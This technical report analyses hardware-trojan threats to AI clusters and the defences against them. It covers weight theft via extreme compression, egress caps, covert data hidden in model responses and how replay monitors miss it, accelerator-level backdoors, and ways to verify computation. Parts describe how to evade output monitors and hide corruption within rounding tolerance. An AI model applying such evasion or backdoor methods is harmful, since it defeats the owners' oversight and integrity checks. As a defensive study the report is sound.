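Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed model has to run quickly and work without repairs. A thief can accept a copy that needs expensive repairs, which allows a smaller file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the file could be. They replaced groups of weights with the closest entries from a short list, then did the same with the differences that remained. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from those entries and trained them further.

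The experiment used the 1.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2, an open model. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing yields about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
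| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The repair used a billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same repair scored 25.6, so the ability came from the stolen weights rather than the extra training.

The larger model lost far more, but the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller one, so the two experiments don't show whether size helps or hurts. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might shrink 160-fold. They based this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not test what the compressed Llama model could do.

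Their ratios also start from 16-bit weights. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearly fourteenfold compression, but it is only sevenfold if the owner already stores each weight in one byte. Tenfold compression of one-byte weights leaves 0.8 bits each, which falls between two of the settings tested on the small model. Tenfold is a sensible planning figure, but nobody has demonstrated it on a model as large as those the caps are meant to protect.

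This compression would be hard for a trojan circuit alone, because sorting weights into groups takes a lot of computation and memory. Rounding each one-byte weight to four bits is much easier but only halves the size. However, a trojan like the one in *A2* could give an attacker's software the privileges it needs to do the harder compression, so an owner should set the cap on the assumption that the attacker can do it.

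Making weights harder to compress helps little. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less regular weights, but this made them only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They also examined a proposal to keep transforming the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker can undo at least part of this. In a test on one layer, the researchers recovered useful weights after a few dozen training steps, although recovering a whole model looked much harder. A hidden watermark in the weights can identify where and when a copy was stolen, but only after the theft.

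### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public plan for an egress cap. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level in a scheme from the research organization RAND. A system at this level could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

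The draft places every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated section of a larger network that itself has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies one site and runs only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave per second, even to the rest of the owner's network. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

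According to the draft, this depends on protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where they aren't, the draft calls for other controls. It also suggests keeping outputs small, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave. Systems that exchange large volumes of data with the model can move inside the enclave.

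A low limit can interfere with training across several sites, which requires frequent exchanges of large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make such training infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites synchronize once a day by transporting drives.

The draft sets no specific bandwidth limit. Owners are to choose one based on model size and the expected attacker, and the draft lists specific values among its open questions. An owner could therefore follow the draft and still choose a limit that lets an attacker exfiltrate the weights within a week.

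Version 0.1, dated March 2026, appears to be the only version so far. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the project behind the standard, lists a draft among the planned results and mentions no later version.

### Secrets too small for a cap

Encryption keys are the clearest example of secrets that a cap cannot protect. RAND warns that algorithmic insights, such as better ways to train a model, can also leak through channels with very little bandwidth. A 500-word page takes up about 24,000 bits as plain text and crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in about 24 milliseconds.

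A trojan could probably steal keys more easily than useful information from the text a model processes. A chip often keeps its keys in a fixed place that someone with the layout might identify. Useful sentences could be anywhere in the text, and a small circuit cannot detect which ones they are.

Only closing the exfiltration path protects a key itself, but the owner can make a stolen key less useful. A key that decrypts a model is useless without the encrypted file, so the owner can keep that file behind the cap too. Changing keys regularly limits what each one opens, but a trojan still in the chip can steal the next key as well.

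### Parts that leave the building

Isolation doesn't help if the trojan stores data in a part that somebody later carries out. Operators return failed accelerators under warranty and resell old servers. An accelerator's stacked memory loses its contents without power, but fuses and small firmware memories keep theirs and could hold keys. Drives can hold entire models. Some data processing units have tens of gigabytes of built-in storage, so a few of them could together hold the trillion-weight model once tenfold compression has reduced it to 100 gigabytes.

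Erasing a part before it leaves is weak protection, because the owner has to rely on the untrusted chip's own report that everything was erased. Destroying every part that can store data before it leaves the site prevents weights and keys from getting out in discarded or returned hardware. But the owner gives up warranty returns and resale value, and the supplier loses the chance to find out why a chip failed. The owner also has to destroy network cards and management controllers, which staff may not think of as storage. The SL5 draft's guidance on tamper protection during a chip's life names design, manufacturing and integration, but not disposal.

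The drives that carry data between enclaves need the same attention, because encryption protects that data in transit only if the chip that encrypts it is sound.

### Emissions and shielding

All working chips emit faint radio waves and draw varying amounts of power, and both depend slightly on the data being processed. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against anyone who measures these signals, and notes that the hardware is hard for outside researchers to study because its designs are secret.

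*Kraken* (2026) applies this kind of attack to neural networks running on a GPU. An attacker who knows the inputs guesses a weight, calculates the intermediate results it would produce and compares them with the measured radiation. The guess that fits best is probably right. The attack doesn't require a trojan. A trojan could make it easier by varying the chip's activity to encode the secret directly, but the attacker would still need a receiver within range.

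Shielding weakens the signal, and information theory shows what this achieves. The highest rate at which a signal can carry data through ordinary random noise is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies used and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Take a signal as strong as the noise across a range of one megahertz. It can carry up to a million bits per second. Shielding that cuts its power by a factor of a million, or 60 decibels, leaves about 1.4 bits per second. The compressed trillion-weight model would then take more than 17,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take three minutes.

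These figures are illustrative, because the starting strength depends on the trojan and the receiver's location. They still show that shielding, like an egress cap, can limit the theft of weights but does little to protect keys. The limit is only as reliable as the owner's measurements of the shielding, which have to include the places where cables and cooling pipes pass through it.

The SL5 draft calls for shielded rooms, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices. Inside the rooms, racks in Weight Enclaves must meet NSA 94-106, the US National Security Agency's specification for enclosures that block radio waves. But the draft leaves open how much the racks must weaken a signal, and whether they must meet the full specification or a reduced one.

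### Data hidden in model responses

A cluster that serves outside users must send them responses, and an attacker can use those responses to extract secrets. The attacker can open an ordinary account, send prompts, which might carry the trojan's trigger, and read the responses. To leak data, the compromised system chooses between two reasonable words, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The response still reads naturally, so a filter that looks for strange text is likely to miss the leak.

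Rinberg and colleagues propose checking responses by running the model again. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software chooses among the likely ones using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the owner records the seed, a second, trusted server can determine which token the first server should have chosen. It can check all the tokens of a finished response in one pass, so checking takes much less computing time than writing the response.

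The two servers sometimes disagree even when both are honest, because chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen. The researchers estimate that more than one choice is possible for about 2% of tokens. The attacker can hide data in those choices, because a deliberate change looks like ordinary rounding.

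Rinberg and colleagues limited the attacker to tokens that the check would accept, which reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5% on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, given a terabyte of traffic a day. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, so it is unclear how much honest traffic the check would flag.

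Compression removes much of this gain. The trillion-weight model above is one terabyte, and if the attacker compresses it tenfold, exfiltrating it takes 20 days instead of 200.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) combine small amounts of evidence from many responses. To calibrate their monitor, they measured how often honest responses differ from the trusted replay and how close to a tie the differing tokens were. The monitor keeps a running score that rises when suspicious differences occur more often than the honest rate allows. They set the alarm so that the chance of even one false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and the serving system resemble those used for calibration.

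They tested four models on 1,000 resampled streams of 250 responses each. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every attack stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. A simple alarm based on the earlier paper's token categories went off on every honest stream and caught none of these attacks. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine the evidence, so this result counts against only one way of using their method.

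An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties. Against such an attacker, the monitor caught every stream from Qwen3-32B at about 0.026 hidden bits per token, but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030, because honest runs of that model already differ more. An owner should assume this attacker when the trojan is in an accelerator, since the accelerator often chooses the tokens and may have access to the seed. At 0.030 bits per token, a 256-bit key needs about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 responses of the test's average length. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still escape.

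Both methods assume an honest verification server. If it contains accelerators with the same trojan, it might reproduce the altered tokens and report no difference. Accelerators of another design would avoid this, but they round differently, which probably gives the attacker more near-ties to hide data in. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot send data through the timing of responses. A check that runs after a response has been sent can only raise an alarm. To block the data, the owner has to hold each response until it passes, which slows the service.

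### A service with millions of users

An egress cap protects a model only if the legitimate outputs are small. Brown and colleagues model a service that sends ten pages of text a day to each of its 100 million daily users, which totals about 280 Mbit/s. With a cap set at that level, an attacker who could use the entire flow could copy out the trillion-weight model in eight hours.

In practice, the attacker receives only what goes to accounts they control, and the stolen data has to fit inside plausible responses. Brown and colleagues therefore calculate the number of days as

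*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*).

*M* is the model's size in bits and *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression. *E* is the number of bits sent to each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The assumed values are 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights for the model, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%. With the maximum values of *N* and *s*, the formula gives these times.

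| What an average user receives per day | Time to steal, uncompressed | Time to steal, compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| All of that and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of that and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, which would noticeably damage the copy if it behaved like the small Qwen2 model. The number of accounts is a guess at how many an attacker could run without attracting attention, and the owner doesn't control it, so these times are not a bound.

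The table still shows that the kind of output matters more than any likely gain from trimming text. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech. The servers that hold the language model's weights then need to send out only text, so they can have a much lower cap than the service as a whole. The image and speech models remain exposed, but they may be less valuable.

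Output checks help most with the remaining text. If the half-percent limit from the Qwen test applied here instead of the 10% hidden share, exfiltration would take about ten years rather than 188 days. It is very uncertain whether the limit applies, because the test used a far smaller model. The test also didn't cover images, speech or video.

The SL5 draft doesn't solve this case, because its network contains no publicly accessible systems. It is written mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to do AI research. A company that also serves the public could keep its best model in an enclave and offer customers a less valuable one from a separate cluster. If it sells access to its best model, the cap will be loose and much of the protection will depend on the verification server being trustworthy.

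## Corruption of training and inference results

A trojan that corrupts results doesn't need to send data out of the cluster, so isolation and egress caps don't prevent the corruption itself, though they may block its trigger. The trojan succeeds only if the rest of the cluster keeps accepting wrong results as correct. If the owner notices in time, restoring a checkpoint from before the corruption undoes most of the harm.

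### Random, gradual and targeted corruption

An attacker who only wants to cause random damage doesn't need to know anything about the model. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. Flipping a single bit in a weight's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, could massively reduce a model's accuracy. In a common format with eight exponent bits, flipping the highest one can multiply a small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. GPUHammer's attacker shares the card with the victim and uses no trojan, but a trojan could do the same damage. The owner would probably notice, because the model would suddenly stop working.

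Steady degradation is harder to notice. The trojan makes each training step slightly less useful, for instance by adding small errors to the gradients, which determine how much each weight changes. The owner ends up with a weaker model after months of work and may blame the data or the model's design.

Targeted changes alter the model's behavior only on chosen inputs. They usually create a backdoor, where the model answers normally until an input contains the attacker's pattern, then gives the answer the attacker wants. Targeted changes require the most knowledge, since the attacker has to work out which numbers to change and the chip has to find them among billions of others.

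How long the damage lasts also depends on when the corruption happens. Errors during training end up in the weights and remain when the model moves to other hardware, but errors during inference, when a finished model answers questions, stop once the owner moves the model to sound chips.

### Backdoors hidden in small accelerators

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a backdoor into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. They ran the altered design on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry the owner can reconfigure, and used it to recognize traffic signs. If a stop sign carried a pattern covering 6.25% of the image, the accelerator classified it as a right-of-way sign.

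The trojan sits in the circuit that loads weights from memory. It compares memory addresses with a stored list and substitutes different weights when one matches. The stored model never changes, so a cryptographic check of the model does not detect the substitution.

Changing seven weights gave the backdoor a 90% success rate before the researchers converted the model to the accelerator's eight-bit numbers. The conversion weakened the backdoor, so they settled on changing 30 weights, which worked on 78.15% of marked signs. Further changes raised this only to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed around 94%, the same as for the model without the backdoor on that accelerator. The circuit grew by 0.24% and ran no slower.

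The maker of an accelerator rarely knows which model it will run, so this attacker has to finish the attack once the device is in use. The attacker copies the model, calculates the changes and loads them into the trojan, perhaps through an update or during servicing.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the return visit by splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker alters one to three neurons so that each produces an unusually high value when a small square appears in the image. These values have no further effect on ordinary hardware. On a compromised chip, the trojan reads a few bits of each value and, when the values cross a threshold, adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

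Amgain and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They tested the attack on three small image classifiers and four standard image datasets. The single-neuron trojan made the classifiers give the attacker's answer for every marked image, and the three-neuron version did so for 93 to 100% of them, compared with at most 0.6% without a trojan. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Two well-known tools for finding backdoored models detected none of the altered models, since they behave normally without the trojan.

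In a gate-level design for a 45-nanometre process, the trojan took up at most 0.1% of the accelerator's area. It used 3.4% of the total power on the smallest accelerator and a negligible share on the other two.

### How far a frontier cluster differs

Amgain and colleagues study custom chips in devices such as cars and sensors, and exclude commercial GPUs and CPUs. A custom chip of this kind may run a single model for its whole life, which makes it much easier to attack with a trojan, because the weights sit at predictable addresses and each neuron may correspond to a known piece of circuitry. In a training cluster, the weights keep changing and software decides which chip handles which computation, so a foundry can't predict either.

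An image classifier is also easy to corrupt because it picks from a short list of labels, so a trojan can determine the answer by raising one score. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the trojan would have to steer many token choices or find the one that decides the answer.

The attackers in these experiments have access that a foundry lacks. Amgain and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the model, but the owner of a large cluster trains its own. When they tried an ordinary data-poisoning attack instead, no single neuron signalled the pattern cleanly enough for a simple circuit to detect. Warnecke and colleagues' attacker must read the model and reprogram the chip after installation. Isolating the cluster stops this attack if the owner closes every link and controls every update. If the cluster runs a model with public weights, the attacker doesn't need to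 steal it and only has to deliver the changes to the chip.

Scale doesn't always help the defender. The *HAMLOCK* circuit stays the same size as the chip grows. Backdoors needn't grow with the model either. Warnecke and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition model by changing only five of the more than 10 million weights they could have altered.

They also suggest shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator, so that the trojan swaps the wrong ones. The owner can do this without changing the model's answers by reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match. But a trojan that recognizes weights by their values could still find them, so shuffling makes the attack harder but does not guarantee a limit on the damage.

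Neither experiment corrupted a model during training. A small circuit could hardly calculate the gradients needed to train a backdoor into a model. It could more plausibly overwrite a few weights just before the owner saves the finished model. An attacker who can get text into the training data may be able to plant a backdoor without a trojan.

### Eclypsium's attack through support chips

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that tampering with data-centre hardware can change a language model's answers. According to a CNN story that Scripps News carried, its researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which greatly raised the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model's answer to a user with chest pain was to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

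Eclypsium's attack generally requires access to a network that reaches a data processing unit or a management controller, and the owner must have left certain protections disabled. It was not a foundry trojan. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and change the server's memory directly, and the change takes less than a minute. Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but says the method isn't specific to Nvidia.

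Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory-access protections block the attack. Two independent experts CNN consulted found the work credible, and one called it fundamentally the same as other direct-memory attacks. In an earlier conference talk that laid the groundwork, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov presented a way to bypass the start-up checks of Nvidia's BlueField 3 data processing unit and then attack the host server's memory.

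The demonstration is still relevant to trojans, because a trojan in a data processing unit would already be in the position that Eclypsium's attacker had to reach. It is also some evidence that changing weights in memory can make a language model give a chosen answer. But the CNN story gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable the effect is.

Memory-access protections limit what a support chip can read and write. They work against a trojan in that chip as long as a different, uncompromised chip enforces them. An owner could also periodically compare the weights in memory with a stored checksum. That would probably expose a change like Eclypsium's, but not a trojan like the one in *Evil from Within*, which swaps weights after they have left memory.

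### Chips that miscalculate by accident

No published case shows a foundry trojan corrupting an AI model. The closest evidence from real data centres is of accidental silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, usually because of a small manufacturing defect or wear.

Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, tested hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook, now Meta, and found hundreds of faulty processors. In one case, files went missing after decompression, and engineers eventually traced the loss to a single processor core. Core 59 always returned 0 when it computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but it correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². The software treated a file with a result of 0 as empty and didn't write it, and the machine's logs showed no problem.

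That core behaved much like a trojan with a data trigger, since it failed every time on certain values and never on most others. Such cores aren't especially rare. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported a few per several thousand machines at Google.

Silent data corruption also affects AI training. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. These counts include only detected errors.

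Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that fixed the order of every operation. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a hardware error.

On the worst server, nearly 3% of the values from one part of the model were wrong, while some servers made no errors in that experiment. The error in the gradients was at most 5.1% as large as the gradients themselves. The training loss, the score engineers watch to see whether a model is improving, looked the same on faulty and healthy machines, even though the weights drifted steadily apart.

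Drift alone did little harm. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. The models' answers differed from each other no more than reshuffling the training data would cause. On a few servers, however, the loss suddenly jumped. Training usually recovered, but on one server the jump came near the end, and the finished model scored 0% on a test where the healthy server's model scored about 91%.

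Later researchers have tried to catch only the errors that harm training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, repeat the latest training step when they detect signs of a harmful update. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, inserted faults to see where they do lasting damage. In the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, faults did the most damage in the calculation of which earlier words matter for the current one. In tests on models of about a billion weights or fewer, repeating that calculation, together with two other measures, kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time.

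Such methods are worth using against accidental errors. They don't guarantee any limit on what a trojan can do, because an attacker can read the same papers and place errors where the methods don't check.

### Why identical chips can agree on a wrong answer

Accidental faults affect individual chips. If one core returns 0 and its neighbours return 156, the owner knows which to replace. Ma and colleagues' method depends on this, since it treats the result that healthy machines share as correct.

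A trojan inserted at the foundry may be present in every copy of the chip. If only the data triggers it, every copy that receives the same data makes the same error. Comparing two such chips then reveals no difference, and a vote among three is unanimous for the wrong answer. Repeating a step on the same chip doesn't reveal the error either, because the same data triggers the trojan again.

Comparing results from identical chips can expose a trojan that depends on something the chips don't share, such as how long each has been running or whether it has received a command. But a foundry-level attacker who expects such comparisons can choose a trigger that depends only on the data, which the chips do share. The owner therefore needs a result from hardware without the same trojan, preferably without doing all the work twice.

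### Recomputing a random sample

Large clusters often train with many groups of accelerators, each of which processes different data with the same weights. Ma and colleagues propose adding a shadow replica, an extra group that repeats the work of one other group at each step and compares the gradients. With 100 ordinary groups, this adds about 1% to the hardware and checks 1% of the work.

More generally, suppose the owner recomputes each piece of work with probability *f*. A corrupted piece escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and *m* corrupted pieces all escape with probability (1 − *f*)ᵐ. The chance of catching at least one is

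*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

| Corrupted pieces (*m*) | Chance of catching one at *f* = 1% | At *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.99% |

The owner can check whole training steps or individual accelerators' shares of a step. Checking shares is better suited to detecting an attack from a foundry. If a trojan fires in 100,000 accelerators during a single step and the owner checks 1% of their shares, about 1,000 of the checked shares will be corrupted. If a single error occurs in only one accelerator, the same check will miss it 99 times out of 100.

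Sampling therefore works well against steady degradation, which needs many corrupted steps to have an effect, but poorly against a single targeted change. An attacker can overwrite 30 weights in one step, and at inference may care about only one answer.

The formula holds only if the trojan cannot detect which pieces the owner will check. Otherwise it can corrupt only the unchecked pieces. Checking can also change how often accidental faults occur. One of Ma and colleagues' servers made errors at every step in one experiment but very few in another, probably because the second experiment's frequent comparisons left its chips less busy.

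The cluster also has to commit to its results before the owner draws the sample. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. Without a commitment, compromised hardware could use a wrong result in the training run and hand over a correct one for inspection. The hash must cover the inputs too, and the owner has to keep them until the draw. If the draw follows immediately, the owner has to store only the latest step.

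Lastly, the hardware that recomputes results must be trustworthy. A shadow replica built from the same type of accelerator catches accidental faults but may repeat a trojan's errors exactly. Using another supplier's accelerators helps only if the same attack hasn't reached both suppliers' chips.

Catching one error doesn't tell the owner when the corruption started. Checking 1% of pieces will probably catch a trojan within 300 pieces if it corrupts every one, but reaching the same confidence takes 30,000 pieces if it corrupts one in 100. The owner needs checkpoints that go back at least that far, and has to recompute the steps between them to find one from before the corruption.

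### Checking matrix products cheaply

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. Suppose an accelerator returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *r*, calculates *A*(*Br*) and compares the result with *Cr*. If the product is right, the two always match. This is Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds.

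The check needs less arithmetic because it never multiplies two matrices together. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the ordinary method needs about *n*³ multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each product needs *n*² multiplications. The ratio is *n*³ ÷ 3*n*² = *n*/3, so for 8192-by-8192 matrices the check takes about 1/2,700 as much arithmetic.

If *r* consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. When a row of *C* contains an error and every entry of *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies the error, at most one of that entry's two possible values can make the row come out right. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of a miss to less than one in a million and still take about 137 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

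As with sampling, the accelerator must deliver *C* before anyone reveals *r*, or a trojan could choose errors that cancel out. Freivalds' test differs in this way from the checksums engineers already use on matrix products, which typically rely on a fixed pattern known in advance. When Ma and colleagues tried such checksums on their faulty servers, the checksums didn't detect errors reliably, even though nobody was trying to evade them.

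The larger obstacle is moving the data. The checker must receive *A*, *B* and *C*, which total about 400 megabytes at two bytes per entry. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second finishes the multiplication in about 1.1 milliseconds. To check every product, the owner would have to send the checker roughly 370 gigabytes per second from each accelerator, more than seven times what a 400 Gbit/s network link can carry. Checking a random 1% of products needs only about 4 gigabytes per second, but then the detection odds in the sampling table apply again.

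Freivalds' test is also limited to matrix multiplication. The weight update is a separate calculation, and a trojan could overwrite a few weights there. The update is simple enough for a checker to repeat in full, provided the checker has the old weights, the gradients and the new weights.

### Outvoting bad gradients

When many groups of accelerators train together, the cluster normally averages their gradients, so one bad value can ruin the result. If nine groups send a gradient of 1 for some weight and a tenth sends 1,000, the mean is about 101, but the median is still 1. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with the median or a similar rule that discards extreme values.

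Robust aggregation needs no trusted copy of the work, but it assumes that only a limited share of the groups is compromised. For the median, that share must be less than half. A trojan in every accelerator breaks this assumption. Honest groups also produce somewhat different results because they process different data, so even a compromised minority can shift the combined result a little without looking extreme.

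A vote on gradients doesn't protect the weight update that follows. In fully sharded training, each accelerator updates its own slice of the weights, and an altered chip can change that slice after the vote. The vote itself also has to run on trustworthy hardware. In some clusters, network switches sum the gradients in transit, so a trojan in a switch could alter the total.

| Check | Errors in many pieces of work | One targeted error |
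|---|---|---|
| Comparing identical chips | No effect if every copy errs alike | No effect if every copy errs alike |
| Recomputing 1% on sound hardware | Limits it: 95% chance of catching one of 300 errors | Misses it 99% of the time |
| Freivalds' test on every matrix product | Stops it in matrix products | Stops it in matrix products, no effect elsewhere |
| Median of gradients | Limits it if most groups are sound, no effect if all are altered | The same, but no effect after the vote |

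### The tolerance that rounding forces

All the ratings in the table depend on the owner being able to tell a wrong result from a right one. This is hard when comparing results from two different kinds of chip, because of the rounding differences that also complicate replaying a model's responses. The order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because numbers of that size are spaced eight apart and the 1 is rounded away, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Different accelerators also keep different numbers of digits between additions, so even chips without trojans rarely agree exactly.

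The owner must therefore choose between comparing identical chips and comparing chips of different designs. Identical chips running the same carefully ordered software can match to the last bit, as Ma and colleagues' healthy servers did, but they may share a trojan. Chips of different designs are less likely to share one, but the owner has to accept small differences between their results, and an attacker can hide errors within that tolerance.

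Freivalds' test shows how wide the tolerance for rounding error can get. Suppose the accelerator rounds each entry of *C* by about 0.2%, which is typical of a 16-bit format used in training. Over a row of 8,192 entries, independent rounding errors add up to about √8192 ≈ 90 times the error in one entry, or nearly a fifth of a typical entry. A trojan could change one entry in the row by that much, and the change would look like ordinary rounding.

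Small errors can do more harm when an attacker chooses their direction. Over 100,000 training steps, random errors of equal size mostly cancel and add up to about √100,000 ≈ 316 times a single error, while errors in the same direction add up to 100,000 times a single error. Later training steps partly correct these errors if they make the model worse on ordinary data. Those steps would do little to correct a backdoor, because the training data seldom or never contains the pattern that triggers it.

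It is unclear how much an attacker could teach a model this way. All the training studies above concern accidental or inserted faults, not errors designed to fit within a tolerance. The errors would also have to push the model in the right direction, which depends on a model the foundry has never seen. Steadily degrading the model within the tolerance seems easier than planting a backdoor.

At inference, the backdoors in *Evil from Within* and *HAMLOCK* change the model's answer, so a check with any reasonable tolerance would expose them if the owner checked that particular answer. The replay that Rinberg and colleagues designed to find stolen data in a model's responses could also be used here. It can check every response, so it avoids the risk of missing an altered answer by checking only a sample. A trojan could still escape detection by deciding only near-ties between tokens. It couldn't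 dictate an arbitrary answer this way, but it could change the answer to a yes-or-no question on which the model was almost undecided, and every later word would then follow from the altered one.

Owners can narrow the gap by recording the differences from many checks and testing whether they are biased in one direction, since a consistent bias shows up in the average even when each error is small. Chips without a trojan may also have a slight bias, so the owner has to measure the normal pattern on hardware and data that the trojan hasn't affected, which is difficult to guarantee.

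Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as none exceeds the format's range. Some inference already uses integers for its matrix products, so the owner can require those products to match exactly across different chips. Training mostly uses numbers that need rounding, but a checker can reproduce the accelerator's rounding step by step if the supplier discloses exactly how the chip adds. This is slow, so it suits a small random sample better than the whole run.

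## Mixing suppliers, tested against the three payloads

Recomputing work on a second kind of accelerator exposes a trojan only if the second kind doesn't contain it too. Similarly, an owner who wants part of the cluster to survive a kill switch needs some accelerators without it. The owner can try to meet both needs by buying from more than one supplier, but how well this works depends on the payload and on how much the suppliers' chips have in common.

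### What two suppliers' chips may share

| What differs between the chips | Attack that no longer reaches both | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Through one company's staff, firmware or update servers | Design blocks, design tools, foundry, memory |
| Design | Through a circuit that both chips would have contained | Design tools, foundry, memory |
| Foundry | From inside one factory | Design blocks, design tools, memory |
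| Memory maker | Through one memory part | Everything else |

Chips from different companies can still share design work, because chip companies license ready-made blocks from other firms and hire partners for parts of the design. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which covers the research organization's data on chip components, names Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner on the TPU and lists Marvell and Alchip among the firms that support Amazon's Trainium accelerator. Broadcom also sells switch chips, so in a cluster of TPUs and Broadcom switches, the same company's engineers could have worked on both. This matters because a corrupt designer is more dangerous than a corrupt manufacturer, according to the NIST white paper on collusion.

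Foundries are even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that TSMC makes chips for all five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are moving their accelerators to the same TSMC process, N3, in the same year, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. An owner who bought from all four would still depend on a single foundry.

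Nobody seems to publish a comparable figure for switch chips. Broadcom is also a TSMC customer, so an owner should assume that accelerators and switches share a foundry unless the suppliers show otherwise.

Packaging and memory offer little more choice. Epoch AI reports that TSMC essentially controls CoWoS, the method that joins a main die to its stacked memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and stacked-memory supply by value in 2025. Accelerators from two of these companies could easily contain memory from the same maker.

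When two suppliers share a foundry, an attacker still has to alter each chip design separately, because each has its own layout. But someone who can reach one customer's layout files may be able to reach another's, and some of the work carries over. For example, if both suppliers use the same cell library, the attacker can use the same confusable pairs of cells against both.

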